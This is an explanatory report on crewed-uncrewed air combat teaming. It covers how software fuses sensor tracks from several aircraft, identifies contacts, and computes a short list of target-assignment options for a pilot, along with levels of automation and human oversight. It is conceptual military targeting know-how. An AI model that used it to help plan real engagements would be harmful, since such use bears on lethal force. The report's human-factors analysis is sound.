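# Manned-unmanned teaming in air combat: target options computed across several aircraft and offered to a pilot

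## What does it mean to offer a pilot target options?

In manned-unmanned teaming, also called crewed-uncrewed teaming, crewed and uncrewed aircraft fly as one formation. The uncrewed aircraft fly themselves and take tasks from a person elsewhere, typically the pilot of a fighter in the same formation.

Such an aircraft flies itself, unlike the Predator and Reaper drones of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which crews on the ground flew by remote link. Birkey, Deptula and Stutzriem (2018) stress this difference in *Manned-Unmanned Aircraft Teaming*, a paper for the Mitchell Institute, a US airpower think tank. Remotely piloted aircraft rely on a data link and GPS, and a capable enemy can jam both, so an uncrewed teammate has to be able to carry on alone. (Their formal definition still includes aircraft that someone operates by remote link.) They wanted cheap uncrewed aircraft to enlarge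 the US Air Force without requiring more pilots. The Air Force was already short of pilots, and it had 185 F-22 fighters and 20 B-2 bombers to cover several possible crises at once.

The US programme that grew out of this thinking buys Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, calls them semi-autonomous. Their software combines rule-following code with machine learning, and they still need a human to carry out a mission. She complained that most of the research had gone into taking people out of the control logic, and very little into how pilots would work with these aircraft.

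Choosing targets is one part of manned-unmanned teaming. Software can combine what all the aircraft in a formation sense, compute which aircraft should engage which target, and show the pilot a short list of options. Each option is a proposed pairing of aircraft with targets, which the pilot may accept, change or reject. An option covers much less than a course of action, which is a fuller plan with routes, timing and supporting aircraft that usually goes to a commander.

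### Who takes part

The pilot has to fly one aircraft while directing the others, which is a heavy workload. Penney recalls that McDonnell's engineers in the 1960s doubted whether one person could manoeuvre the F-4, run its radar, read the scope and work the weapon switches, so they added a second cockpit for someone to manage the sensors and weapons. The F-15 went back to a single seat because better cockpit design and onboard processing allowed it. Teaming brings back some of that workload. JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, forecasts dramatically heavier workloads for pilots who fly alongside AI-piloted wingmen, and cites two-seat versions of new fighters in China and Russia as a possible sign that designers expect the same.

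The uncrewed aircraft contribute sensors and sometimes weapons. They fly themselves, keep clear of each other, and report what they detect.

The air battle manager, an officer on the ground or in a command aircraft, directs fighters and assigns them tasks. If the air battle manager has already given the formation a sector or a particular group of contacts, that assignment affects which target options the pilot is offered. Choosing an option does not necessarily give the pilot weapons release authority, the permission to let a weapon be fired, which someone else may hold.

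Take the smallest case that shows the difficulties: one pilot and two uncrewed aircraft, A and B. The formation's sensors have picked up two contacts, X and Y. Several sensors agree that X is hostile. Y is less clear. Some of the evidence fits a hostile aircraft, but Y could also be friendly or neutral, and nobody has settled the question. (Settling it is the job of combat identification.)

If two uncrewed aircraft, A and B, can each go to contact X, go to contact Y, or hold, there are nine combinations, or seven if both may not go to the same contact. A pilot could look through nine. But n aircraft and m contacts give (m + 1)ⁿ combinations, so four aircraft and six contacts give 7⁴, or 2,401. The pilot needs a shorter list, and whoever writes the rule for shortening it takes part in choosing the targets.

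### Where the list enters the decision cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it using training, experience and existing beliefs. After deciding and acting, the pilot observes the result and repeats the loop. Boyd emphasized orienting most, because a person's orientation governs what they notice and which decisions occur to them. His loop is the best-known version of the decision cycle, though people often reduce it to the advice to complete it faster than the enemy.

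Air forces also use a more procedural sequence for targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Applied to Y, it runs as follows.

1. Find: a sensor detects that something is there.
2. Fix: the formation works out where it is and, as far as it can, what it is.
3. Track: the system keeps a running estimate of Y's position, motion and identity.
4. Target: someone chooses whether to engage Y and with which aircraft, and obtains whatever approval the rules demand.
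5. Engage: the chosen aircraft carries out the decision.
6. Assess: someone checks what happened, and the answer feeds the next round.

The two schemes roughly correspond. Finding, fixing and tracking cover observation and much of orientation, targeting is the decision, engaging is the action, and assessing begins the next observation.

A list of options enters at the fourth step, between orienting and deciding, but the software has already done the orienting needed to produce it. To compute the entry "A to X, B to Y", it must first determine that X and Y are two objects and not one, how likely each is to be hostile, and which of A and B is better placed. The pilot did not make these judgments and may have no time to examine them. X and Y also keep moving while the pilot reads, so an option that was sensible when the software computed it may be a poor one by the time the pilot accepts it.

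Irving Statler of NASA wrote the evaluation that opens AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of a 1992 NATO symposium in Edinburgh. He argued that the problem in most of aviation is partial automation, in which designers expect a person to make the decision but that person has to rely on data from a computer for part of what the decision requires. He worried about any new automation when it was not obvious that the designer had asked what the human should be able to do in the situation, and then what information and control the human must have to do it. He also objected to designers calling everything on a display "information". He wrote that displays present data, and that presenting it at the right time and in a good format does not guarantee that the operator knows enough to decide correctly.

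This matters a great deal for Y but hardly at all for X. A pilot who sees "B to Y" on the display, without the evidence for calling Y hostile, cannot check the option before approving it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, makes approval more likely than rejection.

### Levels of automation

The standard vocabulary for this comes from research on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their manipulators and sensors, and proposed a scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Most people now quote the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Levels two to six are the ones relevant to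 a list of targets.

| Level | What the software does | With A, B, X and Y | What "the pilot decides" amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shows all the alternatives | All nine combinations appear | The pilot compares the whole field and picks |
| 3 | Shows a few | Three of the nine appear | The pilot picks from what the ranking left |
| 4 | Suggests one | "A to X, B holds" | The pilot agrees and gives the order, or thinks of something else unaided |
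| 5 | Carries out one suggestion on approval | The same, with a button to accept | The pilot answers yes or no |
| 6 | Carries out one suggestion unless someone vetoes it in time | "A to X, B to Y" begins when a countdown ends | The pilot may stop it |

At level one, the computer gives no help. From level seven up, it acts first, and the person finds out afterwards, only on asking, or possibly not at all.

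An official could truthfully say "the pilot decides" about every row of that table, but the phrase covers acts that have little in common. At level two the pilot judges the whole problem, while at level three the pilot judges only the options that survived the cut and cannot tell from the display what was left out. Suppose the best move is to send B for a closer look at Y and hold fire until the identification is firmer. If the programmers defined an option as an engagement, that move never appears on the display, and the pilot has to think of it while reading three alternatives that all look reasonable.

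The same suggestion appears on the same display at levels four and five, but level five makes it easier to accept relative to choosing anything else. At level four the pilot has to give A its order by hand whichever way the decision goes. At level five the pilot can accept the suggestion with one press, but rejecting it still means doing all the work of planning an alternative.

The system treats a pilot's silence as refusal at level five and as consent at level six. Suppose a radio call takes the pilot's attention for all of the time allowed. At level five, nothing happens to Y. At level six, B engages an aircraft that may be friendly, and the records would show that a human had the opportunity to intervene. Policy documents describe a human as "in the loop" if the system waits for a person's approval, and "on the loop" if it proceeds unless a person stops it. The phrases are useful for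 that distinction, but "in the loop" covers everything from level two to level five, and a pilot who weighs nine alternatives is doing a very different job from one who presses accept.

The argument for moving up the ladder is that it saves time. JAPCC asks whether the pilot should take every weapons action personally, given that human reaction time may mean losing the position or the opportunity. This concern has some force for X but much less for Y, because the pilot needs the extra seconds to find out what Y is. A single level for the whole system therefore fits badly even in this small example, and one could reasonably want level five for X and level three, with the evidence displayed, for Y.

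Being on the loop has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. According to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), automation had over the previous fifteen years created more and more jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A fighter pilot always has plenty to do, but one who holds a veto over the uncrewed aircraft while busy with everything else has the same mismatch between what they are responsible for and what they do.

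### Four functions, each with its own level

A weakness of a single ladder of automation levels is that it suggests more automation must always mean less human control. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by splitting the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

A plausible teaming system would automate the first two functions almost entirely, since no pilot can merge raw sensor reports from three aircraft by hand. Its decision function might sit at level three and its action function at level five. Saying that the pilot selects the target would then be accurate for only one of the four functions. The estimate that Y is probably hostile would come from the analysis function, in which the pilot had no part. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what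 people do rather than simply replacing it, so the pilot would have a new job, quickly checking the system's analysis, rather than an easier version of the old one.

A system that offers target options is automation in the usual sense, even if it leaves the choice entirely to the pilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. Coming up with options is such a function, since pilots and air battle managers used to do it in their heads and over the radio.

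Experiments can partly answer whether software should do that thinking alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a dynamic control task that separated generating options from selecting among them. When people and the system generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Having the system make the selection lowered workload and raised the operators' awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. These results cast doubt on the natural compromise, in which software offers three options and the pilot adds a fourth, and on the assumption that choosing keeps the operator alert. The task was not air combat and the operators were not choosing targets, so the results do not settle how a target list should work, but they are a reason to test mixed lists in a cockpit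 simulator before trusting them.

### From the Pilot's Associate to networked formations

The idea of software that advises a fighter pilot is more than forty years old. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme and needed applications that Congress would understand. One was the Pilot's Associate, a "virtual crew member" that would help with every cockpit decision that sensors and computers could reasonably support. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* covers the history in some detail. Early studies led to a design with five expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. There was one each for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft's systems, assessing the situation, proposing tactics and communicating with the pilot. The 1987 paper *The Pilot's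 Associate* gives the purpose as improving the pilot's situational awareness by helping to manage information and control the aircraft.

Building began in 1986. Lockheed received $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground one. Both agreed to pay half the development costs, hoping the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. It diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when the situation changed, and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do the computing for 30 minutes of flight. The team had expected this and was counting on faster computers, which turned out to be reasonable. The Air Force was pleased enough to redirect the work towards a system that could go into aircraft within three years. A second demonstration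 in November 1989 added reasoning from less perfect sensor data, and the developers then tried to make the system cope with the pace and uncertainty of battle. By about 1991 it was fairly clear that they would not succeed, and the programme ended without putting the system into service.

The designers wanted the software to make recommendations without questioning the pilot in the middle of a fight, so it had to infer what the pilot was trying to do. It used a graph that linked each possible plan to the goals that plan could serve. A German team described a related civil system in the AGARD volume. When a pilot in a flight simulator left the planned track ahead of a thunderstorm, their program used the course changes to infer whether the pilot meant to go round the storm and return or head for a new waypoint. It gave each explanation a numerical degree of belief, from −1 for certainly false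 to +1 for certainly true. Those first trials were small, and bad weather is a far easier case than an opponent who is trying to mislead everyone. But a target list still depends on the same kind of inference, because options for attacking a target don't help a pilot who means to leave.

Interest in the idea continued after the programme ended. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) proposed such a system for people who fly uncrewed aircraft from thousands of miles away. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) calls AlphaMosaic, AI piloting software then in testing with the US Air Force, "a new attempt at an old idea".

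The biggest change since the 1980s is the network. Military planners began to expect gains in combat power from linking aircraft, ships and ground units so that each could use the others' information. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed ten difficulties this would create for the people supervising such a force, including information overload, biased decisions, team coordination and choosing a suitable level of automation. JAPCC expects AI to process sensor data from the pilot's own aircraft, the other aircraft in the flight and perhaps a much wider network. The Pilot's Associate mostly gave advice that a pilot could check against the instruments in the same cockpit; the fuel valve, for example, was on the pilot's own aircraft. In a networked formation, the evidence that Y is hostile may come from a sensor on B, and the pilot's own aircraft may have no sensor that can detect Y.

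## How do several aircraft build one picture of possible targets?

Before software can propose how to pair aircraft with targets, the aircraft in the formation need a shared list of the objects they have detected. Data fusion combines the reports from their separate sensors into one set of tracks. In the Airbus paper *Multiplatform sensor fusion*, Arévalo Nogales (2024) calls the intended result a common operational picture, to which participants as different as small uncrewed vehicles and ships contribute sensor data.

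Each aircraft first tracks the objects its own sensors detect. The aircraft then exchange tracks, and software on the receiving aircraft converts them to a common time reference and coordinate system, matches tracks of the same object, and merges them.

### Tracking on each aircraft

A detection is one sensor's evidence, at one moment, that something is there. Radar gives a distance and a direction, but an enemy can pick up its signal. An infrared camera sends out nothing and gives a good direction, but it does not measure distance. According to *Disconnected by Design*, J. Michael Dahm's 2025 paper for the Mitchell Institute, the F-35 fighter has a radar, six infrared cameras that cover all directions, and equipment that detects signals from other radars.

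Tracking software joins successive detections of Y into a track. It predicts where Y should be now from Y's last estimated position and velocity, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the new detection. How far it moves the estimate depends on the expected errors in the prediction and the detection. If the prediction has a typical error of 200 metres and the detection has one of 100 metres, the best estimate lies four-fifths of the way from the prediction to the detection, because the weights depend on the squares of the errors. The Kalman filter, the standard method, does this for position and velocity together.

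The filter also produces a covariance matrix, P, which describes how large the errors probably are and in which directions. On a map, P is an ellipse around the estimated position. For a track from an infrared camera, the ellipse is stretched along the line of sight, because the camera measures distance least accurately. If A and B look at Y from different sides, their ellipses cross, and Y probably lies near the crossing. Two aircraft can therefore locate Y much more accurately than either could alone.

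### What the links carry, and what limits them

In principle, every aircraft could send its raw detections to one computer, which would do all the tracking. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (2024) that this central design allows the best possible estimates but fails completely if the central computer fails. If each aircraft does its own tracking and fusion, the others can continue if one is lost, and aircraft can join or leave during the flight.

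The other obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. A track needs six numbers for position and velocity in three dimensions, plus 21 for the covariance matrix that describes their uncertainty. At 32 bits a number, fifty tracks updated once a second take about 43 kilobits per second. Uncompressed video from a single one-megapixel black-and-white camera, at 30 frames a second, takes about 240,000 kilobits per second, so aircraft mostly send tracks. To save more space, some message formats replace the covariance matrix with a single quality grade, and the receiving software then has to assume the orientation of the uncertainty ellipse.

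Link 16 has been the common US and allied data link for decades. It hops between frequencies but broadcasts in every direction, and according to Dahm's Mitchell Institute paper, advanced sensors can readily detect the transmission and locate the aircraft that sent it. The F-35 has a newer link that sends a narrow beam from one aircraft to another. Dahm doubts that any such design will remain undetectable permanently, because countermeasures are improving quickly.

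Jamming drowns a signal at the receiver and does nothing to the transmitter, which is why Dahm prefers one-way broadcasts over long distances. He proposes that a distant headquarters broadcast orders and intelligence, that crewed fighters listen without replying, and that aircraft within a formation talk to each other at very low power over short distances. He thinks China's armed forces have spent 25 years preparing to break the long two-way links on which current US plans depend. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the idea as somewhat at odds with Pentagon thinking, which still favours connecting sensors and weapons around the globe. Dahm is also arguing for more crewed fighters, so his view that uncrewed aircraft will remain dependent on connectivity deserves some caution. His point about links has other support, however, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on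 science. They wanted the Air Force's planned battle management network to give more attention to degraded and denied communications, including parts of the network that have to keep working while cut off.

Links can also be incompatible. The F-22 and the F-35 have different low-visibility links and cannot exchange messages over them directly. A gateway, a radio and computer that translates between links, can connect them, but it may drop any information the receiving format has no field for. Problems can remain even when systems share a standard. *Navy Interoperability*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes how problems multiplied as several data links interacted and different systems interpreted the same standard for matching tracks differently. The matter reached the Chief of Naval Operations, and a team rewrote the rules for how ships and aircraft share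 and process air-picture data.

### One clock and one map

A position report is already out of date when it arrives. A message that waits to be sent or passes through a relay can easily be half a second late, and in that time an airliner cruising at 250 metres per second covers 125 metres. The receiving software therefore uses the estimated velocity to move the track forward to the present, and enlarges the uncertainty ellipse because the object may have turned since the measurement. This only works if the message has an accurate timestamp and the two aircraft's clocks agree.

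Position needs the same treatment. B reports where Y is relative to B, so any error in B's own position or heading passes into the report. If B's heading is off by half a degree, an object 60 kilometres away appears about 520 metres from its true position. Averaging more of B's reports won't help, because they are all wrong in the same direction. The usual remedy is to take an object that both aircraft track well, such as X, measure the steady offset between the two reported positions, and subtract it from every position B sends. This correction assumes that both aircraft are tracking X.

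### Which reports concern the same object

Engineers call this step association or correlation, and it has to come before fusion. Thomas and Turpen (2013) note in *Considerations for multiple hypothesis correlation on tactical platforms* that researchers have studied matching raw measurements to tracks much more thoroughly than matching one track to another. When tracks come from another aircraft, the software never receives the measurements used to build them.

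The basic test compares the gap between two tracks with the error expected in that gap, which is calculated from the errors the two aircraft report for their tracks. Suppose the tracks from aircraft A and B are 300 metres apart along some line. If each track has a typical error of 200 metres, the expected error in the gap is √(200² + 200²), or 283 metres. Two tracks of a single object would be at least 300 metres apart about 29% of the time, so these may well be one object. If each track has a typical error of 100 metres, the expected error falls to 141 metres, and a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time for a single object, so the tracks are probably of two objects.

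With several objects, the software has to match the whole set at once. If aircraft A reports two tracks 600 metres apart and aircraft B reports one halfway between them, B's track could belong to either. A program can keep both explanations until more reports arrive, which is the "multiple hypothesis" approach in Thomas and Turpen's title. But the number of explanations grows quickly, so a program with limited computing time may keep only the most likely ones.

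If the software mistakes one object for two, X appears twice and the software may propose sending both uncrewed aircraft to the same place. If it mistakes two objects for one, Y may vanish from the option list or take on X's identity. CNA describes an analyst named Symborski who, after years of work on the algorithm, saw several tracks become one on the screen during a 2004 exercise at a Marine Corps air operations centre, and who still gets choked up when he recalls it.

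### Counting the same evidence twice

Once the software decides that two tracks concern the same object, it can merge them. The simplest rule adds the information from each track, where information is the inverse of the squared error. If A and B each place Y to within 100 metres and their errors are independent, the merged estimate is accurate to about 71 metres. Gustafsson and Hendeby, in lecture slides on fusion, warn that if the two estimates are based partly on the same information, the merged estimate's confidence intervals are too small.

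Identity is the easiest example. Suppose that, before any evidence, Y is as likely to be hostile as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A then sends a report that is four times as likely if Y is hostile as if it isn't, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If B independently makes an observation of the same strength, the odds rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

Now suppose B never observed anything about Y's identity. It received A's report over the link, merged it into its own track of Y, and sent that track to the pilot's aircraft, which had already received A's report directly. The pilot's aircraft now has messages from two senders, and a simple fusion rule again gives 94%. But both messages rest on the same observation, so the correct figure is 80%. About one in five contacts like this one are not hostile, while the 94% estimate implies only about one in seventeen.

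| What the pilot's aircraft receives | Odds it computes | Probability it computes | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's report | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| A's report and an independent one from B | 16 to 1 | 94% | 94% |
| A's report and B's repetition of it | 16 to 1 | 94% | 80% |
| A's report and two repetitions | 64 to 1 | 98% | 80% |

In a network where tracks can travel in a circle, aircraft A may even receive its own report back as new information. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this problem "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, and consider keeping track of the shared information cumbersome or even impossible in general. An interrupted link makes the problem worse because, when the link is restored, each aircraft sends tracks that already contain information the other sent before the interruption.

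Two reports can also overlap when neither repeats the other. If A and B carry the same kind of sensor, and an unusual feature of Y would mislead both, B's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. For example, given A's report, B's report might be only 1.5 times as likely if Y is hostile as if it is not. The odds that Y is hostile would then be 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Separate position tracks of one target are also correlated, and *Track Fusion Design in Decentralized Target Tracking* (Forsling, 2023) lists common process noise among the main reasons. Both trackers assume that the target will keep flying roughly as before, so when it turns, both tracks lag behind in the same direction, even if the sensors are entirely separate.

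Understating the uncertainty in position also harms the matching step. Because the merged ellipse is too small, the next valid report on Y may fall outside it, and the software may attribute that report to a third object.

### A cautious way to merge positions

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a way to merge two position estimates without knowing how much they have in common. (Forsling and colleagues trace the basic idea to earlier work under the name Gaussian intersection.) Let A's estimate be x₁ with covariance P₁, and B's be x₂ with covariance P₂. The merged estimate x and its covariance P are

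P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Without the weights, these are the formulas for independent estimates, which add all of A's information to all of B's. Covariance intersection gives each a share, and the shares add up to one, so a fact that reached both aircraft never counts for more than once in total. The software picks the ω that makes the merged uncertainty smallest by some measure, such as the sum of the squared errors in each direction.

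As long as P₁ and P₂ don't understate the errors in their own estimates, covariance intersection guarantees that P won't understate the error in the merged estimate, whatever the correlation between those errors. But if B has an undetected heading error, P₂ is too small before the estimates are merged, and covariance intersection doesn't correct it.

Covariance intersection can be less precise than ordinary fusion. If A and B each have typical errors of 100 metres in every direction, and those errors are independent, ordinary fusion reduces the error to 71 metres, while covariance intersection leaves it at 100. This is because the method has to allow for the possibility that B only repeats A, in which case combining them would add no information. In a one-dimensional example from Forsling and colleagues, one estimate has a variance (squared error) of 1 and the other has a variance of 4. Covariance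 intersection keeps the better estimate and ignores the worse one.

Covariance intersection does better when the aircraft view the target from different sides. Suppose A's estimate of Y's position has an error of 100 metres north–south and 400 metres east–west, and B's has the reverse. Independent fusion would reduce the error to 97 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 137 metres, a little worse than 100 but far better than 400. Its variance here is exactly twice that of independent fusion, as Forsling and colleagues also found in their example with perpendicular ellipses.

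Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that, for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, no equally safe formula is less wasteful than this method. (With three or more estimates, the method is not necessarily the best.) Any improvement has to come from knowing something about the correlation, which is often possible in a formation of three aircraft because there are few paths a report can take.

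### Why identity is harder

Covariance intersection protects estimates of position and velocity. Identity is a choice between hostile, friendly and neutral, so an ellipse can't describe the error in it. The same weights can be applied to the odds, which in the example gives 4^½ × 4^½ = 4, the correct 80%. But the guarantee above covers only covariance matrices, and the weights would keep Y at 80% even if B's observation were independent.

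A better safeguard for identity is a record of where each report came from, which engineers call its pedigree. If A's direct message and B's track both list the same radar observation from A at the same moment, the software can count it once. *All-Source Track and Identity Fuser (ATIF)*, BAE Systems' page for its commercial product, describes merged tracks that carry a pedigree along with position and attributes, so the idea is already more than a proposal. Sending the pedigree uses bandwidth, and every link and gateway on the way has to pass it on. It is especially important in a scheme like Dahm's, where a fighter that only listens cannot ask headquarters which reports a broadcast track is based on. Even with a pedigree, the software can't tell when two separate sensors have made the same mistake for the same reason.

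Even with perfect bookkeeping, determining an object's allegiance, known as combat identification, is harder than locating it. Sensors measure position more or less directly, and the next detection soon exposes a bad estimate. Software has to infer allegiance from clues such as the type of aircraft, its radar emissions, its route, and whether it answers a coded radio query. A wrong inference can go uncorrected for as long as the track lasts.

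Each clue is incomplete. Recognising an aircraft's type does not establish which side it is on, since several countries may fly the same type. A correct reply to an encrypted military query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Suppose Y is equally likely to be hostile, friendly or neutral, and one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer because of a fault or a wrong code. Hostile aircraft don't answer, and neither do airliners, which lack the equipment. If Y stays silent, the probability that it is friendly drops to about 5%, while the probabilities that it is hostile or neutral are each about 48%. Software that treated "not friendly" as "hostile" would be wrong about half the time. Opponents also have good reason to disguise their aircraft.

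The result also depends on the starting probability that a contact is hostile, which no sensor measures. The 80% figure assumed that Y was as likely to be hostile as not. If only one contact in ten in that area is hostile, A's report raises the probability to 31%, and two independent reports raise it to 64%. Somebody has to choose the starting figure, perhaps before take-off, and it can easily outweigh the sensor reports.

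Mistakes in matching tracks can also put the wrong identity on an aircraft. If X and Y fly close together and then separate, the software may continue X's track along Y's path, and the hostile label then follows the wrong aircraft. The position errors that caused the swap may last only a few seconds, but the label stays wrong until new evidence contradicts it. Using identity to help match tracks often prevents such swaps, but a wrong identity can then cause the software to match the wrong tracks.

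### From a track to a symbol

The pilot sees the result of this process as a symbol on a map. The Mitchell Institute paper describes how the F-35 fuses information from its own and other sensors into one picture and shows recommendations on a single display, so that pilots can focus on flying and managing the fight instead of operating sensors. This helps a pilot who is also directing two uncrewed aircraft, but it removes the separate readings that might have shown the pilot that the sensors disagreed.

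Most displays mark an object as hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown by shape and colour, so the software has to compare a probability with a threshold. If the designers set the threshold at 75%, X at 99% and Y at 80% both appear as hostile, although one in five objects rated like Y is not. If they choose 90% to be safer, Y correctly appears as unknown. But if the software counts A's report twice, it computes 94% for Y and marks it as hostile.

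The symbol also leaves out other uncertainties. It sits at one point, however large the ellipse around it, and can look the same whether the last detection came a second ago or half a minute ago. It doesn't show that the software nearly treated Y as two objects, or that all the information about Y's identity came from one sensor on one aircraft. Designers can show some of this by drawing the ellipse, fading old tracks or listing the sources beside the symbol, but these additions crowd the screen. The program that computes the options may still have access to the 80% figure when the pilot has only the symbol.

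## How does software turn that picture into a short list?

Once the formation has its tracks, software has to work out which aircraft should engage which target. This task is called target allocation, and its standard form is the weapon-target assignment problem. Operations researchers have studied the problem since the 1950s, mostly for missile defence, so they write about assigning weapons instead of the uncrewed aircraft in this example.

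### The formula

The inputs are a value for each target and a probability of success for each pairing of an aircraft with a target. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, look for the assignment that leaves the least expected value surviving:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, meaning how much it matters to stop it. pᵢⱼ is the probability that aircraft i succeeds against target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that aircraft. xᵢⱼ is 1 if aircraft i goes to target j and 0 otherwise, and each aircraft may go to at most one target. Π multiplies the survival probabilities for the aircraft that go to a target, and Σ adds the results over all targets. A target that no aircraft engages keeps its full value.

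Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the aircraft succeed or fail independently. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) states this assumption, but it is doubtful when two aircraft rely on the same track. Suppose aircraft A succeeds against target X with probability 0.8 and aircraft B with probability 0.6. The formula gives X a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% chance of surviving both. If the shared track is badly wrong one time in ten, causing both aircraft to fail, and their individual success rates stay the same overall, X survives about 13% of the time.

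The formula also covers only a single round, in which all the aircraft act at once. Ahuja and colleagues call this the static version. In the dynamic version, some aircraft act first, someone assesses the result, and the rest then get their tasks. The dynamic version is closer to how a formation would behave, though a dynamic solver can still use a static one for much of its computation.

### The example with numbers

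This example uses invented numbers and assumes for now that both X and Y are hostile. X is worth 10 and Y is worth 6. A succeeds with probability 0.8 against X and 0.7 against Y, while B succeeds with probability 0.6 against X and 0.2 against Y. The nine combinations from the start of the report then have the following totals, where lower is better.

| A | B | Value left if Y is worth 6 | Value left if Y is worth 2 |
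|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| X | Y | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| X | X | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| X | holds | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| holds | X | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Y | Y | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Y | holds | 11.8 | 10.6 |
| holds | Y | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| holds | holds | 16.0 | 12.0 |

The best of the nine plans sends A to Y and B to X, leaving an expected target value of 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. Sending A, the better aircraft, to X, the more valuable target, and B to Y leaves 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.8. This is worse because B is weak against Y but reasonably good against X. Sending both to X also leaves 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8.

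If Y is worth only 2, sending both to X becomes the best choice, at 2.8, and the swap drops to fourth place. The best choice changes at a Y value of about 4.6. The aircraft and contacts are the same in both columns; the only difference is someone's judgment of how much Y matters, made before the pilot saw any list. Who should make that judgment is a question of authority, discussed later. The obvious plan is never the single best one, whatever Y's value.

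*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper on military decision software for the Georgetown think tank CSET, gives an example of the same arrangement on the ground. In the example, software for an Army officer in charge of artillery and missile fires reports likely threats, relays the priority for engaging them, and suggests which units are best able to do it. The software computes the suggestion, but the priority comes from elsewhere.

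Designers must also choose whether to score the attackers or the things they threaten, a distinction made by Hosein and Athans. Suppose two attackers are heading for a base worth 10 and one for a ship worth 6, and any attacker that gets through destroys its target. Two aircraft are defending, and each succeeds half the time. If each attacker is given the value of its target, the best assignment sends one defender against each of the base's attackers. But the base survives only if both defenders succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, so this assignment saves an expected 2.5 and loses the ship. Sending both defenders against the ship's attacker saves an expected 4.5. Scoring the base and ship directly therefore changes the recommendation to defending the ship, but it requires knowing where each attacker is going, and the formation may not have that information.

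Similar reversals occur when the results of one round are available before the next. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), the best policy depends on whether the goal is to finish quickly, to meet a deadline or to save weapons. A pilot shown a "best option" would need to know which of these goals the software used.

### How hard is the search?

Four aircraft and six contacts gave 2,401 combinations, which a computer can score in far less than a second. Ten aircraft and ten contacts give about 26 billion. A computer that scores a billion combinations a second would take 26 seconds, and everything would have moved by then. The same computer would need nearly nine billion years to score the combinations for twenty aircraft and twenty contacts.

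Better methods avoid scoring every combination, but Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem exactly in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Hosein and Athans concluded that one essentially has to check every combination, and that the properties of their version ruled out efficient exact algorithms.

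The 1986 result concerns the worst cases, and many real cases are easier. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. They then solved cases with 80 of each exactly, and came very close to the best answer for 200 of each within a few seconds. Their exact method, branch and bound, rules out whole groups of combinations at once. In the example, suppose the program has already found the obvious plan, at 6.8, and turns to the three combinations in which A holds. It treats B as if it were as good as A, which makes the result look better than it can be. Even then, one such aircraft would leave at least 8, which is worse than 6.8, so the program can discard all three combinations without scoring them.

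More recently, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, also solved large problems exactly in seconds. Having few targets also makes the problem easier. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) includes a method for a fixed number of targets that gets as close to the best answer as the user likes, with a moderate amount of computing time.

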